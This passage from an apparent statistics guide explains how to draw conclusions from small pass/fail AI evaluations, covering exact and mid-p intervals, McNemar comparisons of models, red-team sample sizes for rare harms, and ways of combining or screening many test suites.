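| Uniform prior | 13.3% | 20.7% | 5.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson (exact) | 13.9% | 21.6% | 5.0% |

After 1 failure, the first four methods give an upper limit on the failure rate below 20%, and the last two do not. A developer who is allowed to choose the method after seeing the score can therefore choose the verdict, which is a reason to fix the method in advance.

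The largest comparison for small AI evaluations is Arawjo's. It simulated pass/fail results at 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98%, for sets of up to 100 items, with 2,000 simulated sets for each combination. These are the results for two-sided 95% intervals:

| Interval | Average coverage | Worst-case coverage | Average width (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 21 |
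| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23 |

The Wald interval's worst-case coverage is so low because the interval has zero width when a model passes every item, so it misses any true failure rate above zero. At a true failure rate of 2%, for example, a model passes all of 10 items 82% of the time. Average coverage improves somewhat with more items, but it is only 69% at 15 items and 91% at 100.

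Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval. The Jeffreys interval did about as well, but it is Bayesian, and Arawjo preferred to keep to one school of statistics throughout the paper's software package. The Wilson interval is a reasonable choice for a researcher who reports many scores and wants intervals that are right about 95% of the time. In the worst case, though, it misses the true rate 9.2% of the time instead of 5%. Only the exact interval contained the true rate at least 95% of the time in every case. It was about 2 percentage points wider on average, which is a small drawback for a certificate.

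Two-sided coverage can also mislead a certifier, because it counts misses at both ends of the interval. In the same simulations, a Bayesian interval had average coverage of 94.9% but a worst case of 81.0%. With a uniform prior, such misses can come from the lower end. After 1 failure in 10, the interval starts at 2.3%, so it excludes a true rate of 2%. That miss would not matter to a certifier, because the interval's upper end is still nearly as cautious as the exact one.

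Arawjo did not test the mid-p interval for single scores. The nearest evidence is the Jeffreys result, since Agresti and Gottard cite a finding by Brown, Cai and DasGupta that the two intervals are very similar. They differ most when there are no failures. With 20 items, the one-sided upper limit is then 10.9% for mid-p and 9.0% for Jeffreys, so the Jeffreys simulations probably slightly understate how cautious the mid-p interval is.

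### When the harm is rare

The choice of method matters less as the failure rate in question gets smaller, because every method then needs far more items than evaluators have. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates where this happens for red-team evaluations, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful outputs from a model.

Kaur compares two hypotheses, a harm rate of p and a harm rate half as high. A clean sheet on n independent prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by the likelihood ratio

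[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

A likelihood ratio near 1 means that a run with no failures has hardly changed the odds between two failure rates. If 20 items produce no failures, the ratio for a rate of 20% against 10% is 0.095, so the odds on the higher rate fall by a factor of about 10. For 1% against 0.5%, the same 20 items give a ratio of 0.90. With 520 prompts and no failures, the ratio for 0.1% against 0.05% is 0.77. A failure-free run of a given length is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because even a model with the higher rate would probably have produced one.

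Setting the ratio equal to a target and solving for n gives the number of clean prompts needed. Kaur's figures include the ordinary 5% limit for comparison.

| Aim | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

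How much a score with no failures must lower the odds that a model is unsafe depends on the stakes. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the score has to lower those odds by a factor of 100 before release is the better choice.

The same formula can be solved for the harm rate when the budget is fixed. If an evaluator can run at most N prompts, a run with no harmful outputs can at least halve the odds of a harm rate, relative to a rate half as high, only if the harm rate is about 1.4/N or more. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the feasible maximum, which puts the boundary at about 1.4 in 100,000, or one harmful output in 72,000. Below that rate, no run within the budget is informative by this standard, even if it produces no harmful outputs. The standard is partly a matter of choice, since it depends on the assumed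 budget and on the comparison with a rate half as high. A run of any length with no harmful outputs still gives a valid upper limit on the harm rate. But a different choice of standard would move the boundary by only a modest factor, which would not help much with a harm expected once in ten million uses.

Kaur then compared eight existing test suites with these requirements. The calculations use only the size of each suite and assumed harm rates, so they describe what a result with no failures could show, regardless of the quality of the prompts. Seven of the eight suites are large enough for a harm rate of 1%, which requires 299 prompts, but none is large enough for 0.1%, since the largest has 2,100 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, without a failure 59% of the time. A result with no failures on AdvBench supports an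 upper limit of 0.57%, or about one harmful output in 174.

The mid-p method would change one entry in this audit. XSTest falls short at 1% with its 250 prompts, but the mid-p method requires only 230. XSTest's prompts are safe requests that a model should answer, so a result with no failures would limit the rate of needless refusals. At 0.1%, the mid-p method requires 2,302 prompts with no failures, which is still more than any of the suites has. The method reduces the required number of prompts by about a quarter, which is not enough when a suite is too small by a factor of ten or a thousand.

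Kaur finds that, at a harm rate of 1% and with 520 prompts, observing no harms carries 1.4 times as much evidence as observing one, measured on a logarithmic scale. As Kaur notes, both results are evidence of safety, because a model with a 1% harm rate would have produced about five harms. The comparison therefore does not show that a clean record can outweigh a proven failure. Similarly, in the running example, 0 failures in 20 cuts the odds of a 20% rate against a 10% rate by a factor of 10.5, and 1 failure in 20 still cuts them by a factor of 4.7. If the question is instead whether a model can produce a certain output at all, one reproducible example shows that it can, and no number of passes can rule it out.

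Few developers publish enough data for readers to compute any of these limits. In nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The card reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives an exact two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Because Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, this interval is for the share of prompts that produced such a response. The card does not give the rate per response that a user would encounter.

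For very rare harms, Kaur recommends improving the attempts to provoke the harm rather than adding prompts. Suppose a skilled team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If one complete attempt fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match that. The gain depends on the gap between the two success rates. If a team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed attempts would be weaker evidence of safety than one failed attempt by the first team.

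The percentages in this example are hypothetical, and measuring them is difficult. The first requires a model known to have the dangerous ability, so that the team can measure how often the evaluation detects it. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Trials are also easy to miscount, because a hundred prompts in which each builds on the last reply are one attempt. Entering them as n = 100 with no failures would give an upper limit of 3%, but a single attempt with no failure supports an exact upper limit of only 95%.

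## How should two models be compared on the same few items?

Developers often need to know whether one model fails more often than another, for example whether a new version is safer than the one it replaces. They usually test both models on the same items so that neither gets an easier set by chance.

Suppose the model with 1 failure in 20 replaces an older model that failed 6 of the same items, including the one the new model failed. Fisher's exact test, which is meant for separate sets of items, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.091. It does not account for the older model doing worse on all five items where the two differed.

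### Only the discordant items count

McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses this information by sorting the items into four groups. Here both models passed 14 items, both failed 1, the older model alone failed 5, and the new model alone failed none. Items that exactly one model failed are called discordant.

The null hypothesis is that the two models have the same failure rate. Each model's rate is the probability that both models fail an item plus the probability that it alone fails. Both rates include the first probability, so they are equal exactly when the two models are equally likely to fail an item alone. Under the null hypothesis, each discordant item is therefore equally likely to be a failure by either model. The other 15 items, on which the models agree, do not help to decide which model is worse.

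With m discordant items, the most lopsided split has probability 1/2ᵐ in each direction, so the smallest possible two-sided exact p-value is 2 × 1/2ᵐ, or 2^(1−m). That is 0.125 for 4 discordant items, 0.0625 for 5 and 0.031 for 6, so the exact test needs at least 6 discordant items to reject at the 5% level. The total number of items does not affect this minimum. If two models agree on 495 of 500 items, the smallest possible p-value is still 0.0625, as in the 20-item example.

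This matters when a developer uses the test as a safety check and releases the new version unless it fails significantly more often than the old one. As in the capability evaluation, the test's conservatism makes the risky outcome more likely. A new version that fails up to 5 items the old one passed, and fixes none, will always be released.

### A 5–0 split

The two-sided mid-p value is the exact p-value minus the probability of the observed split. For a 5–0 split, that is 0.0625 − 0.03125, or 0.031, so the new model is significantly better by the mid-p value but not by the exact p-value.

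When there are exactly 5 discordant items, the mid-p test rejects at 5–0 and 0–5. Two equally good models produce one of these splits with probability 2/32, or 6.25%, which is above the stated 5%. (A randomized test would reject at either split with probability φ = 0.80.)

But nobody fixes the number of discordant items in advance. If two equally good models differ on a quarter of items on average, a 20-item evaluation can produce anywhere from 0 to 20 discordant items, and the false-rejection rate depends on that number. The table includes McNemar's original asymptotic test, which uses a normal approximation.

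| Discordant items in 20 | How often this happens | Exact | Mid-p | Asymptotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 22.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 19.0% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 20.2% | 0% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 6 | 16.9% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 7 | 11.2% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 6.1% | 0.8% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 9 or more | 4.1% | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| All evaluations | 100% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 4.9% |

The mid-p test's false positive rate exceeds 5% when there are 5 or 8 discordant items, but 41% of evaluations have 4 or fewer, which is too few for the test to reject. Its false positive rate averaged over all evaluations is 2.5%. Averaging lowers the rate of the mid-p version of Fisher's test in much the same way.

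An evaluator who commits to the mid-p test before running the models can fairly quote the 2.5%. A reader who already knows there were 5 discordant items may prefer the 6.25%, because the number of discordant items does not indicate which model is worse.

The gain in power can be large. Suppose the older model fails everything the new one fails, plus another quarter of all items. With 20 items, the exact test detects the difference 38% of the time, the mid-p test 59%, and the asymptotic test 77%.

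An evaluator can also reject at 5–0 with an exact test by deciding beforehand to test only whether the new model is better. The one-sided p-value for this split is 0.031.

### A 4–0 split on impossible beams

*Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, October 2026) tested whether language models decline engineering problems that have no solution. One experiment used 20 steel beam designs, each with a stated load beyond the point of collapse. Anthropic's Opus 5 answered every problem in two formats. One required a single status, "solved" or "cannot solve", for the whole reply, and the other required a status for each quantity. The experiment compares one model under two prompts rather than two models, but the pairing works the same way.

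Opus 5 rejected 8 of the 20 impossible beams in the first format and 12 in the second. It rejected all 4 discordant beams in the second format only. The exact p-value is 0.125, which Yang and Wang report as 0.12, and the mid-p value is 0.0625. Because 4–0 is the most extreme split of 4 discordant items, neither method could have reached the 5% level. A rise in the rejection rate from 40% to 60% would matter to anyone relying on the model, but the experiment had too few items to establish it or rule it out.

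More items were available in this case, and they did not support the effect. The same change of format produced a 2–5 split in the other direction on 20 impossible designs for spinning disks. Beams and disks together split 6–5, with a p-value of 1.

The study also contains real 5–0 splits. In one, Yang and Wang rewrote the beam problems to state two assumptions that the original had left implicit. Opus 5 rejected none of the 20 impossible beams in the original wording and 5 in the clarified wording. The exact p-value is 0.0625, so the mid-p value would have made this improvement significant. Either way, Opus 5 still accepted 15 of the 20 impossible beams, which is a serious failing. The study's conclusion would not have changed either, because Yang and Wang had decided beforehand that the problem would count as persisting if the model rejected 6 or fewer.

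### Five versions of McNemar's test

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the exact and mid-p tests with three other versions. If b and c are the numbers of discordant items in the two directions, the asymptotic test computes

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and treats z as normally distributed. A second version subtracts 1 from the size of the difference before dividing, a continuity correction that A. L. Edwards proposed in 1948 and that brings the result close to the exact test.

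The third, Suissa and Shuster's exact unconditional test, lets the number of discordant items vary. It ranks every possible result for the given number of items by z. To keep the error guarantee, it then takes the worst case over all possible rates of disagreement, much as Fay and Hunsberger's method takes the worst case for two separate groups.

Fagerland and colleagues calculated each version's false-rejection rate in 9,595 scenarios, combining 19 sample sizes from 10 to 100 pairs, 101 success rates shared by both members of a pair, and five strengths of association between the members. They enumerated every possible result, so the rates contain no simulation error. The power column gives the average number of pairs, over 15 settings, needed for 80% power when the true rates differ by 25 percentage points. The last two columns show the results of applying each version to splits in 20 items.

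| Version | Average size | Average size, 10 to 30 pairs | Largest size | Pairs for 80% power | p-value, 5–0 | p-value, 4–0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.0% | 0.9% | 3.7% | 49 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.9% | 0.9% | 3.6% | 50 | 0.074 | 0.134 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 2.1% | 4.95% | 43 | 0.031 | 0.0625 |
| Exact unconditional | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.95% | 43 | 0.041 | 0.050 |
| Asymptotic | 4.3% | 3.5% | 5.4% | 42 | 0.025 | 0.046 |

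The mid-p test's type I error rate stayed at or below 5% in every scenario, and the test needed six fewer pairs than the exact conditional test. The asymptotic test's error rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never by much. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p and exact unconditional tests for any situation, and the asymptotic test for users who can accept frequent, small violations of the 5% level. They recommend never using the exact conditional test or the continuity-corrected test.

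One of their medical examples shows that coarseness can persist in larger samples. Of 161 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, 22 changed status after a further course of treatment, 16 of them for the better. The exact p-value is 0.053 and the mid-p value is 0.035.

The mid-p test's clean record is strong evidence but not proof, because in every scenario the two results in a pair are either unrelated or tend to agree. If two equally good models disagreed on all of 16 items, the test would wrongly reject 7.7% of the time. Real models are unlikely to disagree this often, because an item that is hard for one is usually hard for others.

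Rare failures are a more common problem in safety work. Fagerland and colleagues caution that their averages heavily weight success rates near 0 and 100%, where every version of the test rejects less often, and that rejection rates in typical studies should be closer to 5%. But safety evaluations often have success rates near those extremes. The mid-p test cannot reject with fewer than 5 discordant items, and if two models each fail 5% of items independently, a 20-item evaluation has 5 or more only 3.6% of the time.

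The exact unconditional test is the better choice for a claim that must keep its stated error rate. It makes the 5–0 split significant, with a p-value of 0.041, without relying on the mid-p test's good record. The 4–0 split is not significant, since its p-value is slightly above 0.05. Only one commercial package offered the test in 2013, but the calculation is short for 20 items.

Recent AI papers still use the versions of McNemar's test that Fagerland and colleagues reject. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant items and the continuity-corrected test otherwise. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the continuity-corrected test throughout.

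### Mid-p as a software default

Arawjo has made the mid-p test easier to adopt. The software package evalstats, released with the paper in September 2026, uses it by default to compare two models on the same 15 to 100 pass/fail items. With fewer than 15 items, the package reports no statistics.

The choice rests on simulations with 20 to 100 items. Arawjo varied the models' pass rates and how strongly their results were related, and added cases in which nearly all disagreements went one way. To measure power, Arawjo simulated true differences of 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations, which are 10 and 20 percentage points for a model that passes half its items. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results and randomly swapped the two models' scores on each item, which made the null hypothesis true by construction.

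| Test | False rejections, synthetic | Highest in any setting | Power | False rejections, real data | Highest in any setting | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact McNemar | 1.0% | 5.3% | 28.4% | 1.7% | 6.3% | 29.0% |
| Mid-p McNemar | 1.9% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 3.2% | 8.7% | 33.5% |
| Wilcoxon | 2.7% | 8.3% | 35.4% | 3.8% | 9.0% | 34.5% |
| Paired t-test | 2.8% | 8.3% | 36.9% | 4.2% | 9.0% | 35.9% |

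Each setting had only 300 simulated evaluations, so an observed rate can easily be one or two percentage points off, and the highest of many such rates will tend to be too high. The exact test, for example, reaches 6.3% here, although its true rate cannot exceed 5%. The mid-p test's 7.7% and 8.7% therefore do not contradict Fagerland and colleagues' exact calculations.

The averages are more informative. The mid-p test has about five percentage points more power than the exact test, and its average false-rejection rate stays well below 5%. With 20 items, that rate is 0.9% on synthetic data and 2.1% on real data. The mid-p test still fails to detect two thirds of real differences.

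Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which ranks items by how much the two scores differ, was slightly more powerful still. Arawjo calls this odd, but it happens because every discordant item on pass/fail data differs by the same amount, so all the ranks are tied. With the usual normal approximation and tie correction, the test then becomes the asymptotic McNemar test.

Arawjo gives two practical reasons for preferring the mid-p test to Wilcoxon's test. First, Wilcoxon's test is not meant for pass/fail data, which might worry the people who receive the results. Second, the mid-p test is more consistent with the confidence interval that evalstats prints beside the p-value. Wilcoxon's test disagreed with that interval about significance roughly three times as often as the mid-p test did. The interval, by Bonett and Price, adds 1 to each of the two discordant counts and 2 to the number of items before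 applying a normal approximation.

For a 5–0 split in 20 items, the 95% interval for the difference in failure rates runs from 1 to 44 percentage points. It excludes zero, which is consistent with the mid-p value of 0.031. For a 4–0 split, the interval runs from −2 to 39 points and includes zero, which is consistent with the mid-p value of 0.0625 but not with the asymptotic p-value of 0.046. Although the 5–0 split is significant, its interval is so wide that the improvement could be negligible or very large.

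### A 15–1 split that did not last

The choice between exact and mid-p values matters only near the cut-off, because a mid-p value is never less than half the exact one. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on solvable and impossible problems. Of the 25 solvable problems, Opus 5 solved six that Opus 4.8 did not, and Opus 4.8 solved none that Opus 5 missed. The exact p-value for this 6–0 split is 0.031, but correcting for six comparisons raises it to 0.16. With mid-p values, the corrected figure would have been 0.078, which is still not significant.

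On 21 impossible problems in Yang and Wang's first round, Opus 5 rejected 15 that Opus 4.8 accepted, and the reverse happened once, for an exact McNemar p-value of 0.0005. They began a second round about a day later with the same problems and prompts, and the counts fell to 2 and 0. On the full set of 30 impossible problems, Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 in three earlier runs but rejected 12 in the second round. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether its behaviour varied more between runs than the first three had suggested. McNemar's test assumes that the two models' failure rates stay fixed, so no version of its p-value allows for a shift that affects many items at once. An evaluator can detect such a shift only by running both models again on another day.

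## How should several coarse evaluations be combined?

Lancaster proposed the mid-p value to help combine the results of several small discrete experiments. Safety evaluators face the same problem when a model has taken several short test suites and none is conclusive alone. Suppose a model takes five independent suites of 20 items and fails 1 item in each. The exact p-value for each suite is 0.069, so no single suite certifies the model at the 5% level, but the five results together are much stronger evidence than one.

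The most popular way to combine p-values is Fisher's method, which works with their product. If a p-value is uniform under the null hypothesis, minus twice its natural logarithm follows a chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. The sum of k independent terms of this kind follows a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. In terms of the product L of the k p-values, the combined p-value is

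L · [1 + ℓ + ℓ²/2! + … + ℓᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)!], where ℓ = −ln L

The bracket corrects for the fact that a product of several numbers below 1 is small even when nothing unusual has happened. Five exact p-values of 0.069 have a product of about 1.6 in a million, and the bracket raises this to a combined p-value of 0.003. Five mid-p values of 0.040 give a combined p-value of 0.0004.

Fisher's method accumulates the upward bias of exact p-values. If the true failure rate is 20% on all five suites, the combined test at the 5% level rejects 0.8% of the time with exact p-values and 3.7% with mid-p values.

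### Adding up the failures

An evaluator who has the counts can pool them. The model failed 5 of 100 items in total, which gives an exact p-value of 0.00002 against a failure rate of 20%. This is about 150 times smaller than the p-value from Fisher's method with exact p-values. If the suites share one failure rate, the total number of failures contains all the information about that rate, and no test at the same level is more powerful than the randomized test on the total.

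Pooling does not strictly require the suites to have equal failure rates. When the rates differ, the total number of failures varies less than a binomial count with the same average rate, so a very low total is no more likely than under that binomial. The pooled test therefore still supports the claim that the average failure rate over the 100 items is below 20%. But it weights each suite by its number of items and uses a single threshold. An evaluator who tolerates a 20% failure rate on one hazard and 1% on another cannot add the failures together. Fisher's method can combine such suites because each p-value is calculated against its own suite's threshold.

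Neither method shows that every suite is safe. The table compares the original record with one in which the model fails no items in four suites and 5 items in the fifth.

| Method | 1 failure in each suite | 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled count, exact | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Fisher's method, exact p-values | 0.003 | 0.00008 |
| Fisher's method, mid-p values | 0.0004 | 0.000008 |
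| Largest single exact p-value | 0.069 | 0.80 |

Fisher's method ranks the second record as stronger evidence, although the model failed a quarter of the items in one suite. Its null hypothesis is that all five failure rates are at least 20%, so rejecting it shows only that at least one rate is lower. To claim that all five are below 20%, an evaluator has to test each suite separately and certify the model only if it passes every test. The five tests need no multiple-testing correction, because a wrong certification requires the model to pass the test for a suite on which its true failure rate is at least 20%, which happens at most 5% of the time. Neither record in the table would meet this standard. Combining results helps when several suites measure the same thing, but it cannot make up for weak evidence on a separate hazard.

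### Guarantees for mid-p inputs

The 3.7% error rate above applies only to five suites of 20 items. Wang points out that methods such as Fisher's, which are exact for uniform p-values, can exceed their level for some sets of independent mid-p values. A general guarantee therefore requires a more conservative test. Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues calculated how much more conservative, using the fact that mid-p values are no more spread out than uniform ones in the sense of the convex order.

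One of their bounds applies to the average. If n independent mid-p values average 1/2 − t, the combined p-value is at most

exp(−6nt²)

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that uses only the range of the values and their mean, has a 2 in place of the 6. For 100 mid-p values with an average of 0.4, the new bound is 0.0025 and Hoeffding's is 0.14. Another bound applies to Fisher's statistic F, minus twice the sum of the logarithms. When F is at least 2n, the combined p-value is at most

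exp[n − F/2 − n·ln(2n/F)]

They also prove that the ordinary chi-square calculation is safe when there are enough mid-p values with identical distributions, but the theorem gives no minimum number.

For the five suites with 1 failure each, the best guarantee for Fisher's statistic with mid-p values is 0.005. Exact p-values gave 0.003, also with a guarantee, so using mid-p values gains nothing here. Averaging the mid-p values works far better. The sharpest form of the bound on the average is never more than (2.718 × the average mid-p value)ⁿ, which is 0.00002 for these suites, about the same as pooling. The bound is also very sensitive to a single bad suite, and rises to 0.01 for the record with no failures in four suites and 5 in the fifth.

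An evaluator who knows the size of each suite can avoid general bounds by listing every possible combination of five scores and adding up the null probabilities of those whose mid-p values have a product no larger than the observed one. For 1 failure in each suite, this gives a combined p-value of 0.00007, so the chi-square figure of 0.0004 was conservative.

The general bounds matter more when the tests are extremely coarse. Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues simulated tests with only two possible p-values, 1/2 and 1. In one setting with 100 such tests, mid-p values with the guaranteed bound detected the effect almost every time at a 5% false positive rate, while exact p-values almost never did. Randomized p-values tended to do even better, which the researchers called a disappointment.

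Their real example is an attack that a team of security testers staged on the computer network of Los Alamos National Laboratory. The data cover 58 days and about 18,000 computers. For each pair of computers with no connection on the first day, the test statistic was the time until one first connected to the other. Most pairs never connected, and each of these had an exact p-value of 1, which adds nothing to Fisher's statistic but still adds 2 degrees of freedom. With exact p-values, Fisher's method ranked the main attacking computer joint 8,118th most suspicious. The computer ranked 2nd with mid-p values and the guaranteed bound, and 9th with randomized p-values.

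The combined mid-p result had a p-value of about 1, so it was far from significant despite the impressive ranking. The same method ranked the other three attacking computers 384th, 550th and 1,079th. Averaging the mid-p values ranked the main computer 8th and gave a p-value of about one in ten million, so the average was better for raising an alarm.

Evidence can also look weaker when a guaranteed bound replaces an approximation. Barnard combined two experiments with mid-p values of 1/7 and 1/9 by standardising and adding them, and found "serious evidence" against the null hypothesis using a normal approximation. The corresponding bound from Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues is 0.12. A third experiment with the same result as the second would have lowered the bound to 0.036.

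### When the suites are not independent

All these calculations assume that the suites are independent. Suites that reuse prompt templates, or share a grader that repeatedly makes the same mistake, violate this assumption. Wang simulated tests of 40 trials each and applied the bound on the average mid-p value at the 5% level. With a correlation of only 0.2 between the tests, the false-rejection rate rose to about 40%.

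For suites with unknown dependence, Wang proves a bound on the weighted geometric mean, the product of the mid-p values after raising each to the power of its weight, where the weights add up to 1. Under the null hypothesis,

P(weighted geometric mean ≤ α) ≤ 2.718 · α

where 2.718 is the mathematical constant e. The weights can even be random, provided they do not depend on the mid-p values, so an evaluator could take them from an earlier round of testing. The multiplier for ordinary p-values is the same, so mid-p inputs cost nothing extra here.

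The result is valid but weak. Five mid-p values of 0.040 have a geometric mean of 0.040, and multiplying by 2.718 gives 0.11, which is weaker evidence than the 0.069 from a single suite. The combined result is weak because the method allows for the possibility that the five suites are near copies of one another, in which case their agreement adds little.

### Converting to e-values and multiplying

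E-values, the measure of evidence behind Koning's graded certificates, average at most 1 under the null hypothesis. By Markov's inequality, an e-value reaches 20 at most 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true, so an evaluator can reject at the 5% level when it does. Wang shows that a standard formula for turning p-values into e-values also works for mid-p values:

E = P^(−1/2) − 1

For a uniform P, the average of E is the area under this curve between 0 and 1, which is 1. The curve is convex, so replacing P with the less spread-out mid-p value cannot raise the average. For 20 items at a true failure rate of 20%, the average with the mid-p value is 0.89.

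| Failures in 20 | Mid-p value | Converted e-value | Likelihood ratio, 5% against 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 12.2 | 31.1 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 0.138 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.309 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Independent e-values can be multiplied, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. If five suites have 1 failure each, and each gives an e-value of 4.0, the product is about 1,000, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.001. If the suites might be dependent, the evaluator has to average the e-values instead, and the result is still 4.0.

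Each entry in the last column is itself an e-value, as *Hypothesis testing with e-values* explains, and the product of the entries for the five suites is about 12,000. An evaluator who has the counts and can name in advance a plausible failure rate for a good model should use these e-values. The conversion formula is for cases where only the mid-p values are available.

E-values are less powerful than p-values in a single evaluation. Zero failures on 20 items gives an exact p-value of 0.012 but a converted e-value of only 12.2, below the 20 needed to certify the model. With 1 failure in each suite, Fisher's method with exact p-values reaches 0.030 after two suites, whereas the product of e-values passes 20 only after three. Wang showed how to recover some of this power. If the evaluator fixes the number of suites in advance and converts the exact p-value instead of the mid-p value for one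 of them, the product needs to reach only 10. Two suites with 1 failure each then give 2.8 × 4.0, or about 11, so the model passes.

The product has lower power, but the evaluator does not have to decide in advance how many suites to run. The evaluator can check the product after every suite and stop once it reaches 20, because a model at the threshold has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that value. Fisher's method does not protect against stopping at a favourable moment. The product must include every suite that was run, so a developer who leaves out a bad result loses the 5% guarantee.

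### Screening many hazards

Sometimes an evaluator wants to find the one hazard that exceeds its threshold rather than pool evidence across hazards. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks for each of 20 hazards, and the null hypothesis for each hazard is a solve rate of at most 20%. As in the single capability evaluation, the exact test raises an alarm when the model solves 8 or more tasks. If every true solve rate is exactly 20%, the chance of at least one false alarm among the 20 hazards is 48%.

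This chance is the family-wise error rate. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by testing each of the m hypotheses at level 0.05/m, here 0.0025. Coarseness matters a lot at such low levels.

| Tasks solved in 20 | Exact p-value | Mid-p value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.032 | 0.021 |
| 9 | 0.0100 | 0.0063 |
| 10 | 0.0026 | 0.0016 |
| 11 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |

With exact p-values, an alarm now requires 11 solved tasks, because the p-value for 10 is just above the cut-off. The family-wise error rate is 1.1%, and a hazard with a true solve rate of 50% sets off its alarm 41% of the time. With mid-p values, 10 solved tasks are enough, which raises the error rate to 5.1% and the chance of catching that hazard to 59%. The better detection is worth the extra false alarms when an alarm leads to further testing.

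A correction by R. E. Tarone, which Habiger illustrates, recovers power without relaxing the guarantee. It sets aside the tests that are too coarse to ever reject and divides the 5% among the rest. Suppose eight of the 20 hazards had only 3 tasks each. Their smallest possible p-value is 0.008, so they could never raise an alarm at the corrected level. Dividing the 5% by the remaining 12 hazards instead of all 20 gives a level of 0.0042, and the exact test then raises the alarm at 10 solved tasks. The evaluator should report the eight hazards as untested, because a reader could mistake a missing alarm for a good result.

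When there are many hazards, an evaluator may accept a few false alarms as long as most alarms are real. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections, counted as zero if there are none. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls it at level α as follows:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most iα/m.
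3. Reject the hypotheses with the i smallest p-values.

Suppose the model solves 9 of 20 tasks for each of three hazards and at most 7 for each of the other 17. For the procedure to flag the three hazards, the third-smallest p-value must be at most 3 × 0.05/20, or 0.0075. The procedure therefore flags nothing with the exact p-value of 0.0100, but flags all three with the mid-p value of 0.0063.

The usual proof of the procedure does not cover mid-p values, which can fall below a given level too often. Chen and Sarkar (2019), in *On Benjamini-Hochberg procedure applied to mid p-values*, looked for conditions under which it still works. They studied independent two-sided tests that compare two counts or two success rates. If m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true, a sufficient condition is

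f ≤ (1 − m₀/m) · α / m₀

Here f is the null probability, in the test with the smallest total count, of the least extreme score whose mid-p value is at most α. If all the null hypotheses are true, the condition fails and the procedure can exceed its level. In the 20-hazard example, it raises at least one false alarm 5.1% of the time when every solve rate is exactly 20%.

Chen and Sarkar admit that the condition is restrictive. In their example, eight of ten null hypotheses are false, and the smallest test still needs a total count of about 120. A safety screen would usually have few real hazards. With two real hazards among 20, the right-hand side is 0.0003, far below the probability of any boundary score in a 20-task test.

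In their simulations, which used 20 to 100,000 hypotheses with 50% to 95% true nulls, the false discovery rate stayed within 5% even where the condition did not necessarily hold. They also reanalysed a comparison of two HIV subtypes at 68 positions in the virus's proteins. The procedure made 15 discoveries with exact p-values and 16 with mid-p values. An adaptive version, which estimates the share of true nulls and relaxes the cut-offs accordingly, made 16 with exact p-values and 25 with mid-p values. Chen and Sarkar could not prove that the adaptive version controls the false discovery rate with mid-p values, so the nine extra discoveries are better treated as tentative.

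Randomized p-values avoid the problem because they are exactly uniform at the threshold, so the standard proof applies to independent tests. In the simulations, an adaptive procedure that used them had about the same power as the adaptive mid-p version, but its results varied more from run to run. Averaging each p-value over many random draws would make it stable but, as Chen and Sarkar point out, would also turn it into a mid-p value. In a hazard screen, each hazard also needs its own random number, so two evaluators with identical scores could publish different lists of hazards.

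Reporting φ, as Habiger recommends, avoids this. At the Bonferroni level of 0.0025, a hazard with 10 solved tasks has a φ of 0.95, so a test of exactly that size would almost always include it on the list. The exact test would leave it off.

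## Can the score itself be made less coarse?

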